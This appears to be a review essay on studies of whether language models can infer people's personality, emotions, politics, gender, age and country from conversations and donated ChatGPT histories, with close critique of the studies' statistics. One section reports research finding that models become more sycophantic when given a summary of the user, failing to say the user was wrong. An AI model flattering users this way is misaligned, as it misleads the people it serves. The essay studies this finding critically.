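Asking people personal questions doesn't guarantee that a model will infer their personality well. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used recorded interviews with 555 American adults from studies of how people adjust to stressful events and changes. Interviewers asked about daily activities, a recent difficult experience, how the person had coped, and other negative and positive events. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words. In the same session, participants filled in the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two items per trait, and 518 gave complete and valid answers.

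OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored the transcripts. The highest correlation with the self-reports was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini's conscientiousness scores. No model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait, and Llama's scores for extraversion and neuroticism both correlated at -0.10. The models also predicted the answers to the ten individual items and did best on "tends to be lazy" (0.27), perhaps because people openly admit to putting things off. All three models had slightly negative correlations for "is outgoing, sociable".

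The researchers then sorted the trait scores into low, moderate and high, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value was 0.058, for neuroticism. GPT-4.1 Mini put 37% of people in the right category, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The paper also reports that in most conditions over 70% of predictions were at most one category off, but with three categories, a program that always answers "moderate" would score 100% on that measure.

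Models also placed far too many people in the high category for agreeableness and conscientiousness, in some cases almost 300 more than the roughly 100 whose own answers put them there. On Facebook, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had underestimated the same two traits. The kind of text probably accounts for some of this difference, since people who tell an interviewer how they coped with a crisis tend to sound responsible and considerate. Repeated runs on 50 of the transcripts gave very similar scores, so the errors are mostly systematic, and asking the same model again would not remove them.

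Zhu and colleagues found little benefit from prompting a model to reason step by step. But their "zero-shot" prompt for the five traits contains the same three reasoning steps as the step-by-step prompt, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether reasoning helps. They also removed punctuation from the transcripts and shortened repetitions and filler phrases, which may have carried some information.

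The same group's earlier study, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), used 102 interviews, 94% of them with men. The correlations for GPT-4o, a larger model, ranged from -0.06 to 0.18, so small models alone can't explain the poor results. The researchers had deleted common function words, which early author profiling relied on heavily.

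Results can look even worse when a model must decide whether a trait is present or absent. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four small open models on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Each of its 135 experiments combined one model, one trait, one dataset and one of two prompts. Only 13 reached an F1 score of 0.5 for both classes, the score that coin tosses would achieve on evenly split data. The best result, about 0.6 for both classes, came from the small model Mistral judging agreeableness from Facebook updates.

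A longer prompt that described the trait nearly eliminated unusable answers, but it also made the models more likely to answer "present". No model did clearly better than older programs, which typically score about 0.6 according to Di Cursi and colleagues.

These tests were harsh. The median Reddit text had only 25 words, and the cut-off counted only people with high scores as having a trait. A yes-or-no label also discards most of the information in a questionnaire, because it separates people just above the cut-off from those just below it and groups them with people at the extreme. The short prompt for the open models also instructed them to evaluate the content of the text and "not the person". A model that followed this instruction closely would label a quiet person's account of a party as extraverted. This may be one reason extraversion was among the hardest traits in these tests, although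 it was among the easiest for the chatbots that asked questions.

### How an unreliable questionnaire limits the correlation

Even a perfect judge of personality could not match a questionnaire perfectly, because people's answers contain random error. Someone may misread an item or answer differently after a bad morning. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that isn't error. Random error increases the spread of the scores without making them any more similar to the model's scores, so it lowers the correlation:

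observed r = true r × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of model's scores)

If the model is perfect, the true correlation and the reliability of its scores are both 1, so its highest possible correlation with the questionnaire scores is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, show how low this ceiling can be. They compared ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the answers of 1,214 Italian Facebook users to a ten-item questionnaire. They estimated the questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how closely a person's answers to the items for one trait agree. Alpha was 0.70 for extraversion, which gives a ceiling of 0.84, but only 0.32 for agreeableness, which gives a ceiling of 0.57.

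When Marengo and colleagues combined both models and two years of posts, the correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. Correcting for error in the questionnaire raised the average from 0.17 to 0.25, close to the 0.29 that Peters and Matz found with a much longer questionnaire. The correction may be somewhat too large, because alpha can understate the reliability of a short questionnaire. The two items for a trait often cover different sides of it, so the answers can disagree even if both are accurate.

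The BFI-10 in the interview studies has the same weakness, but that alone can't explain their results. If the BFI-10's reliability were 0.5, correcting for this would raise Zhu and colleagues' best correlation for a trait from 0.25 to 0.35, but the correlations near zero would stay near zero.

GPT-4o and Gemini agreed with each other much more than with the Facebook users' own questionnaire answers. The two models' combined ratings over two years correlated with each other at between 0.58 for neuroticism and 0.83 for extraversion. The models evidently draw similar conclusions from the same posts, but those conclusions often differ from the users' answers, so agreement between models is poor evidence that either is right about the person.

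### Profiles that users judge for themselves

Some researchers ask participants whether a description fits them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American students to replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with one based on GPT-4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, mostly about coursework, writing, health and other everyday matters. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then each read every student's whole history and wrote a paragraph of up to 100 words about the student's political views and another about the student's personality.

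Students found GPT-4.1 Mini's account of their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. They rated the personality profiles higher, and the models declined to guess personality much less often than politics. Jain and colleagues suggest that everyday queries reveal more about personality than about politics.

Another possible reason is that vague descriptions are easy to accept. One political profile in the study's survey describes the user as pragmatic and open to nuance, with views typical of moderates or independents. It cites the user's "attention to health details" as evidence of support for public health and scientific integrity. Many committed liberals and conservatives would recognise themselves in most of this profile, and 28 of the 38 students had described themselves as liberal or conservative.

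Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. In a classroom demonstration that Bertram Forer published in 1949, every student received the same personality sketch but believed it was their own test result. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. The participants in Matšenas and colleagues' experiment also rated their results about 4 out of 5, whether these came from the chats or from the questionnaire. They did so even for agreeableness, where the two methods gave significantly different scores, so we can't tell from these ratings which method was right.

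A better test would show each participant a second profile written about someone else and check whether people prefer their own. Researchers could also ask the model for a definite answer, such as a position on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and compare it with what the participant said beforehand.

### Does a better picture of the user lead to more agreement?

Jain and colleagues collected the ratings to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or echo their views. They measured it in two ways and got different results.

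The test of personal advice used ten everyday conflicts from Reddit in which forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a summary of the user's personality, drawn from the chat history, raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

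However, replies were not significantly more agreeable when the user had rated the model's personality profile as more accurate. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable when given unrelated synthetic conversations. The increase therefore seems to depend more on having extra text, or on the instruction to personalize, than on an accurate picture of the user.

For politics, the models explained policies on ten topics, once with the student's chat history and once without it, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their views on a four-point scale. Adding the history did not by itself make a significant difference, but the match was closer for students who had found the model's profile of their politics accurate. When students had rated the profile "very accurate", their match ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini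 than when the model had declined to guess.

This fits the idea that a model must infer a user's politics before it can echo them. But it could also arise because students who rate generously tend to approve of both the profile and the explanations. The regression has no term to separate that habit from a real change in the model's answers. Steering the model's picture of the user would test the idea more directly.

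### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that report correlations with questionnaire scores. The figures for Marengo and colleagues are uncorrected.

| Study | What the model read | Items per trait | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats | 10 | 0.46 on average |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a bot that assesses personality | 12 | 0.44 on average |
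| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | 20 | 0.29 on average |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook posts | 2 | 0.17 on average |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with an ordinary assistant | 12 | 0.12 on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interview about recent events | 2 | 0.25 at best |

The best-supported explanation is that the results depend on whether the conversation brings up relevant information, because Peters, Cerf and Matz varied this at random and kept the model and the questionnaire the same. This may also help explain the interview results, since the interviews dealt largely with temporary states. A firefighter's account of a terrible call-out reveals a lot about the job and the firefighter's feelings that day, but less about whether the firefighter is usually more anxious than other people.

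The amount of text matters mainly when there is very little of it. With the first 100 words of an interview, most of the correlations in Zhu and colleagues' study were below 0.06. With 1,000 words they rose to as much as 0.22, and the full transcripts did no better. On Facebook, 20 updates (about 340 words) gave much of the accuracy of 200 updates. A long chat history full of spreadsheet formulas may therefore reveal less about someone's personality than 15 replies to well-chosen questions.

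## Studies of emotion: observers' labels against what the speaker felt

Emotions might seem easier to infer from one conversation than personality, because they change as the conversation does. Researchers usually test how well systems infer them with a task called emotion recognition in conversation. A system receives a transcript, sometimes with sound and video, and assigns each utterance one emotion from a short list. Its score depends on how well its answers match the dataset's labels, which usually come from observers.

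### Two standard datasets and recent scores

*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), one of the most widely used emotion datasets, contains about 13,000 utterances from the television comedy *Friends*. Three graduate students watched the clip of each utterance and labelled it as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral, and the majority label was used. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was 0.34 in an earlier dataset of *Friends* dialogues, whose annotators saw only the transcripts. For the line "I was surprised to see a kangaroo in a World War epic", one annotator chose surprise, one anger and one joy. Because the speakers are fictional characters, there are no actual feelings to check the labels against.

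The other standard dataset, IEMOCAP, contains scripted and improvised conversations between ten actors working in pairs. At least three observers labelled the emotion in each utterance, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.4. Some of the actors also rated their own emotions, which makes the dataset useful for comparing observers' labels with speakers' own.

In MELD's test set, 1,256 of the 2,610 utterances are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" is right 48% of the time. Its weighted F1 is 0.31 and its macro-F1 is 0.09. Zhu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report one of the better recent systems in *CLEAR*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset's labels and gave it up to ten earlier utterances, images of the speaker's face and a description of the voice. The table compares this system with simpler classifiers that Zhu's team trained on single utterances, and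 with a general model, not trained for the task, that Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) tested in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*.

| System on MELD | Input | Trained on MELD | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | None | No | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Emotion2vec classifier | Voice, one utterance | Yes | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa classifier | Words, one utterance | Yes | 0.65 | 0.49 |
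| Llama 70B | Transcript so far | No | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| CLEAR | Transcript, voice and face | Yes | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Without training on the task, Llama does about as well as a much smaller text classifier that was trained on it. CLEAR's F1 was 0.82 for neutral utterances but only 0.40 for fear, which has 50 examples in the test set. On IEMOCAP, whose six emotions are closer in frequency, the same method had a weighted F1 of 0.77 and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

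Results that depend on the voice are of little use for judging typed chats. On MELD, words are much more informative than the voice, as the table shows, but on IEMOCAP the two simple classifiers scored similarly, with a macro-F1 of 0.66 for words and 0.63 for voice. Voice assistants must also transcribe what they hear, and transcription errors make the words less useful. In *From Generative to Discriminative*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) used a speech recogniser that made about 32 errors per 100 words on MELD. Adding its transcripts to the audio raised their model's macro-F1 by 5.7 points, while correct transcripts raised it by 13.9.

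### Where the errors cluster

Ben Khalifa and colleagues investigated whether the problem lies in the models' understanding of emotions or in the labels. They gave four models (Llama 70B, Qwen 32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Mistral 7B) the target utterance and everything said before it, with the speakers' names but no sound or video. Besides MELD, they used EmoryNLP, which also comes from *Friends* but includes subtler labels such as "peaceful" and "powerful", and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

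All four models had trouble with rare emotions. Weighted F1 makes this hard to see, especially on DailyDialog, where 83% of utterances are neutral. The models scored between 0.63 and 0.77 on that measure, but always answering "neutral" would score roughly 0.75. Their macro-F1 was between 0.32 and 0.41. On EmoryNLP, the best weighted F1 was only 0.39, and no model exceeded an F1 of about 0.11 for "peaceful" or "powerful".

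Some of the reported errors may come from how answers were worded and scored rather than from misread emotions. Qwen's F1 for "joy" on MELD was 0, although it scored 0.56 for "happiness" on DailyDialog. It may have written "happiness" where MELD required "joy". Qwen's reported macro-F1 on MELD, 0.37, is the sum of its seven class scores divided by eight, as it would be if answers outside the list were counted as an eighth class with a score of 0. The same is true of GPT-OSS, whose seven scores average 0.50 rather than the reported 0.43.

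To find patterns in the errors, the researchers read 300 misclassified utterances and then searched the full test sets automatically for the features they had noticed. On DailyDialog, the models misclassified about 45 to 50% of utterances that contained a negation or an exclamation mark. The next highest error rates were for utterances with interjections, such as "ugh", and for questions. Short replies had looked difficult in the first reading but caused fewer errors.

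The pattern was similar in all four models, which Ben Khalifa and colleagues take as a sign of problems in the benchmarks. But it may also arise because people use exclamation marks mostly when they express an emotion, and the models are worse at recognising emotions than neutral utterances. Comparing angry utterances with and without an exclamation mark, for instance, would help show which explanation is right.

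### What happened when four people labelled the utterances again

The stronger evidence about the labels comes from having four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four datasets. At least four of the five labels, counting the original, matched for only 35% of the utterances, and most of those were neutral. Average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.43 for MELD, where they also had sound or video, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP.

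The researchers made sure every emotion appeared in the samples. If that gave rare emotions more weight than they have in the full datasets, the 35% understates agreement on ordinary dialogue. Still, when people disagree this much, treating one label as the only correct answer is hard to defend. Annotators disagreed most often when the speaker's intention was unclear, or when an utterance had several purposes or no emotion words.

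Ben Khalifa and colleagues then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched at least one of the five labels. Under this rule, the accuracy of eight models ranged from 79% to 93% on MELD and from 74% to 93% on EmoryNLP. This suggests that many apparent errors are reasonable readings of the text. However, the rule is easiest to satisfy when people disagree. If five annotators choose three different emotions from a list of seven, a random guess would count as correct 43% of the time. The models also still missed fear and disgust, so ambiguous labels do not explain all their errors. A useful comparison would be how often a sixth person matches at least one of the five labels.

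### How models group emotions, and what a persona changes

Some disagreements are between closely related emotions, such as anger and disgust. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues examined whether models treat specific emotions as varieties of broader ones in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2026). They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions of situations, appended "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded the probability that a Llama model gave to each of 135 emotion words as the next word.

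For every pair of words, they multiplied the two probabilities in each situation and added up the results:

C(a, b) = sum over situations of P(a) × P(b)

Dividing C(a, b) by the total for word a shows how strongly b goes with a. If "joy" is likely wherever "optimism" is likely, but the reverse is true less often, the method places optimism under joy. Larger Llama models had larger and deeper trees, with branches that resembled the groups psychologists use. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, had no meaningful tree.

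This organisation helps explain why accuracy depends so much on how specific the labels are. In another test, GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotions without naming the emotion. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, identified the exact emotion in 15.2% of cases but the right one of six broad groups in 87.1%. The correct answer was the emotion GPT-4o had been told to depict, so the test involves neither an observer nor anyone who felt the emotion.

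Okawa and colleagues also added personas to the prompt, as in "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". With the persona of a physically disabled person, Llama answered "frustration" in 26.5% of all scenarios. It often labeled other negative emotions as shame for an Asian persona and as guilt for a Hindu one. It was more likely to label sadness as anger for a Black persona, and more likely to answer "fear" for a poor woman.

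A comparison group of 60 people showed some of the same tendencies, often more strongly. Women more often read anger scenarios as fear, and Black participants more often read fear scenarios as anger, though the second result is uncertain because only 16 participants were Black. The persona in these prompts is the person judging a situation, not a user describing their own feelings. The experiment therefore shows that a stated identity can change which emotion Llama names, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot misreads disabled or Asian users.

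### Authors who labelled their own posts

Li and colleagues, whose F1 scores were cited earlier, studied 729 recent posts. The writers labelled their own emotions and could mark several per post. For each post, the researchers then recruited three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same posts.

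By majority vote within each group, the models scored a macro-F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for annotators similar to the author and 0.28 for the other annotators. Precision was almost the same in all three groups (0.36 to 0.38), so the models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. Majority voting may have helped the models, because an emotion counted only if most of the group chose it, and the models generally agreed with one another more than the people did.

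When the researchers scored annotators individually, those similar to the author did only slightly better, with an average F1 of 0.30 compared with 0.28 for the rest. Adding the author's age, gender and race to the models' prompts made a statistically significant difference, but the median F1 stayed at 0.40.

How openly the writer had expressed the emotion mattered more. Observers did well with posts that contained "happy" or "thank you", but badly with one introducing a pet dove, a post the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some writers also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

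Only 44% of these posts were text alone, and the rest included images. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tests models on the text of Reddit posts in which the writers had named their emotion, with that word hidden. The models' guesses matched the writers' words poorly, although showing the models a few examples seemed to help. The test is hard because several emotion words may fit the gap equally well.

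### Customers who believed they were talking to a chatbot

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) has the setting closest to everyday chatbot use. In the study, 179 Dutch speakers, mostly students, played customers in typed conversations with what they were told was a chatbot. A person actually wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first of their 12 conversations, and three observers labelled the same messages.

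The observers agreed fairly well with one another but not with the participants. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.61 among the observers and 0.21 between observers and participants. In over 70% of the cases where either side marked fear, relief or admiration, only the participant had marked it. For desire and gratitude, only the observers had marked the emotion in 91% and 56% of such cases, respectively.

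Labat and colleagues suggest that the observers relied on explicit words such as "thank you" and "want". A customer who writes "thank you" after a long dispute may mainly feel relief, or may only be polite. But some of the gap probably comes from the labels, which only the observers were trained to use. Few people would call wanting a refund an emotion. The problems were also invented, so participants may not have felt what a real customer would.

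### Speakers who rated how they felt

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used two scales instead of named emotions. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation from calm to excited. The main test used MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their own valence and activation immediately after each monologue.

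The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference between their means)

Here A and B are the two sets of ratings. Like r, the coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none, but it also falls if one set is consistently higher or more spread out than the other. The table shows results for a speech model and a text model, both trained on observers' ratings of podcasts, and for the general language model gpt-oss-20B, which received only the transcripts and was not trained for the task.

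| Comparison on MuSE | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech model with observers | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Speech model with speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Text model with observers | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Text model with speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-20B with speakers | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Observers with speakers | -0.18 | 0.35 |

The speech model could predict how excited a speaker sounded to observers, but not how excited the speaker felt. Valence, or how positive or negative the emotion was, was easier to predict, but the text model's predictions agreed only about half as well with speakers' ratings as with observers' ratings. Part of the drop may be because observers rated segments of about 12 seconds while speakers rated the whole monologue.

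On IEMOCAP, the gap was much smaller. Observers' agreement with the actors' own ratings was 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. Working from the transcripts, gpt-oss-20B reached 0.40 for valence. The actors rated themselves while watching the recordings, so they saw and heard much the same evidence as the observers. El-Tawil and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the closer match.

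Agreement with speakers improved most when they talked about something important to them. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B rate the personal significance of each text from 1 to 5. At the highest level, its agreement with speakers on valence was 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. At the two lowest levels, it was near 0 on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP.

This finding is plausible but needs a more independent test. The same model rated both significance and valence, so it may have given high significance to texts whose emotion it found obvious. Important stories may also be either very happy or very sad, which would make agreement easier than on emotionally mild ones. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence on MuSE, but important stories at both extremes could also produce that result.

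### One moment or an average over time

If a single text is a noisy sign of how someone feels, many texts should give a better estimate of how they usually feel. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10,090 short essays by 120 American service workers. The workers wrote about their feelings up to three times a day during 14-day periods and rated their own valence and arousal (also called activation) each time. For a second dataset, 180 people wrote about news articles and rated their empathy and distress.

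The researchers ran each essay through several small language models and trained a linear model to predict the ratings from the activations. They tested it only on people whose essays were not in the training data. For longer periods, they averaged both the activations and the ratings. The table gives the correlations for one version of HaRT, a model designed to take a writer's earlier texts into account.

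| Self-rating | One essay | 14-day average | Person's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Arousal | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Empathy | 0.75 | Not tested | 0.62 |
| Distress | 0.70 | Not tested | 0.65 |

Averaging over a person's essays raises the chance of ranking two cases correctly on valence from about 73% to 80%, because random errors in single essays and ratings partly cancel out. Empathy was easier to predict from one essay, perhaps because it depends heavily on the news article, and averaging over several articles hides the differences between them. Arousal was difficult to predict throughout, as it was in the monologues.

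These correlations with self-reports are high, but the first group had been asked to write about how they felt, which is much closer to explicit disclosure than a request for help with a spreadsheet. The linear model also learned from writers' own ratings, whereas the podcast models learned from observers' ratings.

### What a high benchmark score means

A model that perfectly reproduced the observers' valence ratings on MuSE would score 1 on the benchmark, but its agreement with the speakers would be only 0.35, hardly better than the 0.34 that gpt-oss-20B already achieves. On IEMOCAP, a model with the same perfect score would have an agreement of 0.78 with the actors. A high score on observer labels therefore means that a model interprets people as an attentive observer would, and how well its ratings also match their feelings depends on how much they show.

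For many replies, a chatbot only needs to read a message as an observer would. It can respond sensibly to an angry message even if the writer is only pretending to be angry. The difference between what observers perceive and what the writer feels matters more when people hide their feelings, as the customers' unnoticed fear illustrates, and most of all when someone is suicidal. Testing whether models recognize what users feel requires self-reports from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Labat and colleagues collected self-reports in a similar setting but trained and scored their models on the observers' labels.

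## Studies of donated chat histories

ChatGPT users can download a file of all their conversations. Researchers can invite people to donate this file and answer questions about themselves, then check a model's guesses from the chats against those answers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such collection from 300 users. They requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They then uploaded the files to the researchers' website and completed a survey about their background and chatbot use.

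Data donation is the study design closest to everyday chatbot use, because donors wrote their messages in private and for their own purposes, mostly before they had heard of the study. The labels are mostly self-reports. However, donors are volunteers from paid-task platforms who are willing to share private chats, and they can delete anything embarrassing first. The studies so far have mainly collected data on lasting attributes, such as gender and personality, so they can't show how well a model recognises a passing mood.

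### Guessing country, gender and age from filtered chats

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether a model can still profile users after messages in which they describe themselves are removed. Their 1,057 donors came from India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190). Donors stated their age and country in a survey, and the recruitment platform recorded their gender as male or female.

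The researchers first had Llama 3.3 70B search all 1.24 million donated messages for personal information, and it flagged 34.5%. About a quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% mood or personality, while only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender. The median user's first flagged message came 14% of the way through their history. The researchers told the model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, which made the labelling generous.

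For the main test, the researchers removed the messages that Llama had flagged as self-identifying. Its instructions gave examples such as "I am 25", "As a mother" and "As an Indian". The same model then read the remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and guessed the user's country, gender and age bracket. The table compares its results with the majority baseline and with a text floor, a conventional classifier trained on the donors' words, writing style and topics.

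| Attribute | Majority baseline, weighted F1 | Trained classifier, weighted F1 | Llama, weighted F1 | Majority baseline, accuracy | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

Llama's result for country is strong, although the trained classifier looks like a weak comparison. The classifier should have recognised nearly all Brazilians by their Portuguese, and if it did, its score for the other three countries was barely better than always guessing India. For gender, Llama was right ten percentage points more often than always guessing "male" would be. For age, Llama was only slightly better than the trained classifier, though it needed no labelled examples.

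These results show that removing explicit disclosures does not prevent inference, but Llama may not have relied on subtle features of style, because some obvious clues remained. Portuguese text stayed in, and the filter's instructions did not mention place names. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which seems to use the same donation, reports that software replaced names and places with generic tokens when the files arrived, but such software usually misses some of them. Grammar can also reveal gender without any self-description. A man writing in Portuguese thanks the chatbot with "obrigado" and a woman with "obrigada", and Hindi verbs often differ in the same way.

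Zaman and Garimella argue that using the same model as filter and reader is fair, because the reader has no knowledge that the filter lacked. But the filter judged messages one at a time, whereas the reader could combine clues from hundreds. The reader could also use any disclosure the filter missed. Running the reader on the unfiltered histories would show how much the filter reduced its accuracy.

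### How much of a history the model needs

The researchers repeated each guess 20 times, starting with the first 5% of a user's messages and adding another 5% each time. Accuracy for gender was 73% with the first 5% and 76% with the full history. It rose from 59% to 81% for country and from 43% to 52% for age. Donors had sent about 1,000 messages each on average, so 5% can mean several dozen messages.

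More text did not always help. Llama placed 94% of Brazilians correctly when given a quarter of their chat history, but only 81% when given all of it.

Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a history the model needed before its guess became right and stayed right. The median was 5% for both country and gender, and 70% for age. This measure makes inference look faster than it is, because it leaves out users for whom the model never settled on the right answer. A model that answers "male" by default would also identify every man immediately. Among users whose gender the model settled on correctly, it needed an average of 37% of the history for women and 21% for men.

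### Women, older users and Pakistanis

Llama identified 89% of the men correctly but only 50% of the women. It classified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, but only 56 of the 697 men (8%) as women. For most of its other errors on women, it gave no usable answer.

The weighted F1 of 0.76 hides this difference because nearly two thirds of the donors were men:

(697 × 0.84 + 360 × 0.61) / 1,057 = 0.76

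The F1 score was 0.84 for men and 0.61 for women. Age is a more extreme case, because even with the full histories the model identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. They made up under 6% of the donors, so even a perfect F1 for this group would have raised the weighted average by less than 0.06. The macro-F1 for age was 0.38, compared with a weighted F1 of 0.51.

Llama correctly identified the country of 95% of Indians, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. Of its 200 errors, 113 placed the user in the United States or Britain. According to the paper's discussion, about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis were misplaced in this way, but those two groups account for about 140 errors, which is more than the 113 American and British guesses. The precision figure for India implies that about 60 people from the other three countries were classified as Indian,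 presumably including many Pakistanis.

To find out why the model made these guesses, the researchers read 600 of its written explanations, 200 for each attribute. They found four recurring associations:

- Questions about programming, Linux or finance suggested a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggested someone in the United States or Britain.
- Fluent English without local words or currency suggested an American.
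- Modern software and current interests suggested a young person.

A second researcher checked a tenth of the explanations and agreed with 91.7% of the classifications. The explanations fit the errors well. For example, the model placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets. But a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer. A better test would be to change only the subject of a user's questions, such as from Linux to cookery, and repeat the guess.

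An association like this can be harmful even if it makes the model more accurate overall. Suppose that 80 of 100 people who ask about Linux are men. Answering "male" for all of them is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about every woman, and further Linux questions from those women will only reinforce the error. The same may apply to the guesses that donors were American. Llama had no information that the donors came from four particular countries, and many fluent English speakers who use ChatGPT do live in the United States. But a chatbot that relies on this pattern may give a user in Lagos American prices or legal advice.

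It is hard to say how common such errors are among chatbot users in general. The donors were younger, more technically skilled and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. The study also tested only one model, which is well behind the frontier models of late 2026. A newer model might draw on better evidence, or it might make the same associations more confidently.

### Chats compared with search and video histories

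A subgroup of 212 Indian donors answered more questions, including how they had voted in India's 2024 general election. They also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, which allows a comparison between chats and older sources of personal data for the same people. The table shows Llama's weighted F1 on each source.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | Google searches |
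|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Vote | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Inferences from ChatGPT histories scored highest for age, education and vote. Inferences from search histories were better for religion and income, and slightly better for gender. Zaman and Garimella suggest that people search directly for prayers, products or rituals, but describe their circumstances at more length to a chatbot.

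Some of these differences amount to only a few people. Of the 38 women in the subgroup, Llama identified about 20 from chats and 23 from Google searches. The gender scores are higher than those for the full group mainly because 82% of the subgroup were men. Always answering "male" would score 0.74, and Llama still identified only 53% of the women from their chats. It didn't identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources, so that failure isn't specific to chat.

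The figure for voting is the nearest thing yet to a test of political inference from private chats, and it is inconclusive. Llama had to choose between the ruling party, the main opposition and another party. If a share p of the participants gave the same answer, a program that always gave that answer would have a weighted F1 of

p × 2p / (1 + p)

If two thirds had voted the same way, always guessing the majority vote would score 0.53, slightly above Llama's 0.52. Zaman and Garimella report no majority baseline for this comparison, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the chats revealed anything about people's votes. Religion has the same problem. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and in a group with that share, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same as Llama's score from chats. The score of 0.83 from YouTube searches is more convincing because it is above that baseline.

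### Personality in real chat histories

The questionnaire experiments left open whether people reveal more of their personality to a chatbot when they have a real reason to use it. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users, an average of 93 each. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the users lived in the United States and Britain and completed a standard personality test.

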